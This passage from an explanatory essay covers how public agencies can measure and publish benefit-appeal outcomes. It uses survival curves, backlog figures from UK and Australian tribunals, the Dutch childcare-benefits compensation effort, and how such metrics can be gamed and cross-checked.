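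Statisticians avoid this bias with a survival curve, named for its use in following medical patients, which shows the share of people still waiting after a given number of days. For these ten appeals, the curve starts at 100 per cent, falls by ten points at each closure and stays at 50 per cent from day 50 to day 60, where it ends because nobody has yet waited longer.

In practice, people appeal on different days, so some open cases are older than others. Suppose two of the five open appeals are only 25 days old. The office knows they will take more than 25 days but not whether they will take more than 50. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual solution in 1958. The office counts each case for as long as it has been able to observe it. Each time a case closes, the office multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of cases still under observation that stayed open.

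| Day | Cases observed | Cases closed | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 0.80 × 5/6 = 0.67 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 × 4/5 = 0.53 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.53 × 3/4 = 0.40 |

Only six cases are left to observe on day 30, because two have closed and the two recent ones drop out after day 25. The method assumes the recent appeals will proceed much like the older ones. If half the reviewers have just resigned, the curve will be too optimistic.

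A curve meant to show corrections has to treat dismissed appeals separately. In the example of ten appeals filed together, suppose the two closed on days 20 and 40 were dismissed. By day 60, three of the ten people have had a correction. If the office treated the dismissed cases like recent ones and stopped observing them, the Kaplan–Meier calculation would give 34 per cent, as if those two people might still get their money like everyone else. The office should instead keep them in the denominator and show how many people have had a correction, had a dismissal or are still waiting at each point in time, using what statisticians call a cumulative incidence curve.

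Open cases matter because they affect how long new appellants will wait. Britain's social security tribunal closed 31,000 cases in April to June 2026, and these were 37 weeks old on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). It received 46,000 new cases in the same period and had 129,000 open at the end of June, 63 per cent more than a year before. At 31,000 a quarter, the tribunal would need about 54 weeks to clear them even if nobody else appealed. Someone who appealed in June should expect to wait much longer than 37 weeks, unless the tribunal speeds up. The count of open cases may be about 5,000 too high, but correcting it would only reduce the estimate to 52 weeks. In early 2013, social security appeals took 18 weeks on average, according to IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*.

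Deciding cases faster at one stage can also lengthen the queue at the next. The median time for a PIP reconsideration was 87 days in October 2025 and 79 in January 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. By April it had fallen to 43. The department had added decision-makers and completed 91,000 reconsiderations in the three months to April, 42 per cent more than a year earlier. Only about a quarter of them changed the award. Many of the other claimants could then go to the tribunal, where new PIP appeals rose by 52 per cent. Part of the wait may have moved from the department's statistics to the tribunal's, and neither body measures the claimant's whole wait through to payment.

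When American states rechecked everyone's Medicaid eligibility after the pandemic, the federal government required them to report how many hearings had been pending for more than 90 days. This count tests compliance with the 90-day limit better than the average length of finished cases does, because a state cannot improve the count by leaving its oldest cases open. The same count at 60 days would suit food assistance.

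### Compensating parents in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefit over small errors or missing papers and demanded back everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Correcting the decisions has since become a large public operation.

By 8 April 2021, 31,325 parents had asked for compensation, and the authority had completed 1,607 full assessments. It did not complete its 31,325th assessment until the last four months of 2023. By the end of 2025, it had assessed almost all of the 69,577 applicants and recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. The authority awarded them an average of about 40,400 euros each.

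A quick first check was meant to identify victims early, but the authority recognised about 14,740 parents, a third of the total, as victims only in the full assessment. That assessment gave staff more time and let parents tell their own story.

Parents and others affected had also filed 19,903 objections, of which the authority had closed 11,200. In 2025 it closed 5,597, about 50 per cent more than in 2024. But it received 5,713 new ones, so the number still open rose slightly, to 8,703. Of the formal decisions, 37 per cent went at least partly in the objector's favour. Almost half of the closed cases ended in a settlement or withdrawal and are not counted in that percentage. Some of the settlements were probably wins for the parents, so the overturn rate is a poor measure of how often the authority was wrong.

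The minimum compensation is 30,000 euros, and parents who lost more can claim additional damages. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a 3 July letter to parliament, reports more than 20,000 such claims, with about 26,000 expected. The committee that originally assessed them would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to faster routes and aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. One of these routes, MijnHerstel, had dealt with just over 500 parents after half a year, and about 75 had signed a settlement. The government has budgeted 11.3 billion euros in total, according to written answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

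Legal deadlines did not solve the problem. The authority must pay a penalty when it decides too late, but in June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that these penalties were no longer an effective incentive. The state secretary agreed and admitted that the system had been unable to handle so many parents in time. A penalty can make an office prioritize a neglected task, but it does not provide trained staff.

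Fast and generous compensation can also go to people who were not victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said that the authority's records showed whether it had sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent had replied, so nobody could settle the question from the records alone. Checking would mean assessing every parent again, which she refused to do because it would cause great distress and further delay. Her refusal is defensible, since the state had promised parents that they could keep the money. But it leaves the number of parents the state recognised as victims, 43,753, an uncertain guide to how many decisions were wrong.

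### What an office should publish

A few measures are enough for the housing-benefit office, as long as readers see them together. Each can be gamed, though some tricks are easy to detect.

| Measure | How an office could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Timely correction rate with its interval, and the number of people not corrected in time | Audit the sample hastily, so that few errors turn up | Outsiders decide part of the sample again |
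| Of all appeals filed in a month, the shares corrected, dismissed and still open after eight weeks | Register telephone appeals as "enquiries" | Compare call records with registered appeals |
| Number of open appeals and the age of the oldest tenth | Close old cases as incomplete or press people to withdraw | Call a sample of people whose appeals ended without a decision |
| Median time from successful appeal to payment, and the time for the slowest tenth | Record the day an official orders the payment | Use the bank's payment file |
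| Overturn rate, with reasons | Label every reversal "new evidence"; concede strong cases before they count | Include conceded cases; an auditor reads a sample |

Dishonestly improving one of these figures will often make another worse. If the office leaves difficult appeals undecided, the median time to payment may look excellent, but the age of the oldest cases will keep rising. Closing those cases as incomplete would lower that age but raise the share of dismissals. The temptation to manipulate a figure will be strongest if the programme director's bonus depends on that figure alone.

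Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal already publishes several such figures side by side. For July 2026, ART (2026) lists 1,571 finished appeals about study visas, a median time of 70 weeks, and 54,250 cases still on hand. The tribunal changed the decision in 48 per cent of cases. At July's pace, it would need almost three years to clear the cases on hand, which the median alone does not show.

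Percentages can mislead when published without the underlying counts, as American insurers' new figures show. KFF notes that an insurer reporting that it approved 0 per cent of appeals need not reveal whether it rejected them all or never received any. Insurers must publish how quickly they answer a request, typically within about a day, but not how long patients wait for a reversal after a denial. They also do not have to break the figures down by type of treatment. Such a breakdown matters because insurers deny requests for care after a hospital stay far more often than other requests, according to government audits cited in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

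The housing-benefit office should likewise break down its measures by characteristics such as wage pattern, disability and preferred language, and by whether the model recommended the refusal. Suppose 500 of the 800 wrongly refused tenants have irregular wages, and 35 of those 500 get their money in time, compared with 49 of the other 300. The overall rate is 10.5 per cent, but it is 7 per cent for tenants with irregular wages and 16 per cent for the rest.

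To get reliable figures for a smaller group, the office can sample a larger share of that group's files, but it must then weight the results by group size. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,500 unappealed refusals concern irregular wages, and specialists re-examine 200 of these and 200 of the others. They find 40 errors in the irregular-wage files and 5 in the others, which suggests about 400 wrong refusals among the 2,000 and 188 among the remaining 7,500, or 588 in all. Without weighting, the office would apply the combined rate of 45 errors in 400 files to all 9,500 refusals and get 1,069, an overestimate of about 80 per cent.

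Some groups will be too small for a yearly figure. If the office wrongly refused nine tenants who needed a sign-language interpreter and corrected one refusal in time, the rate of 11 per cent would mean very little, and a neighbour might recognise one of the tenants. The office can combine several years of data before publishing such a figure, but it should look into the nine cases straight away.
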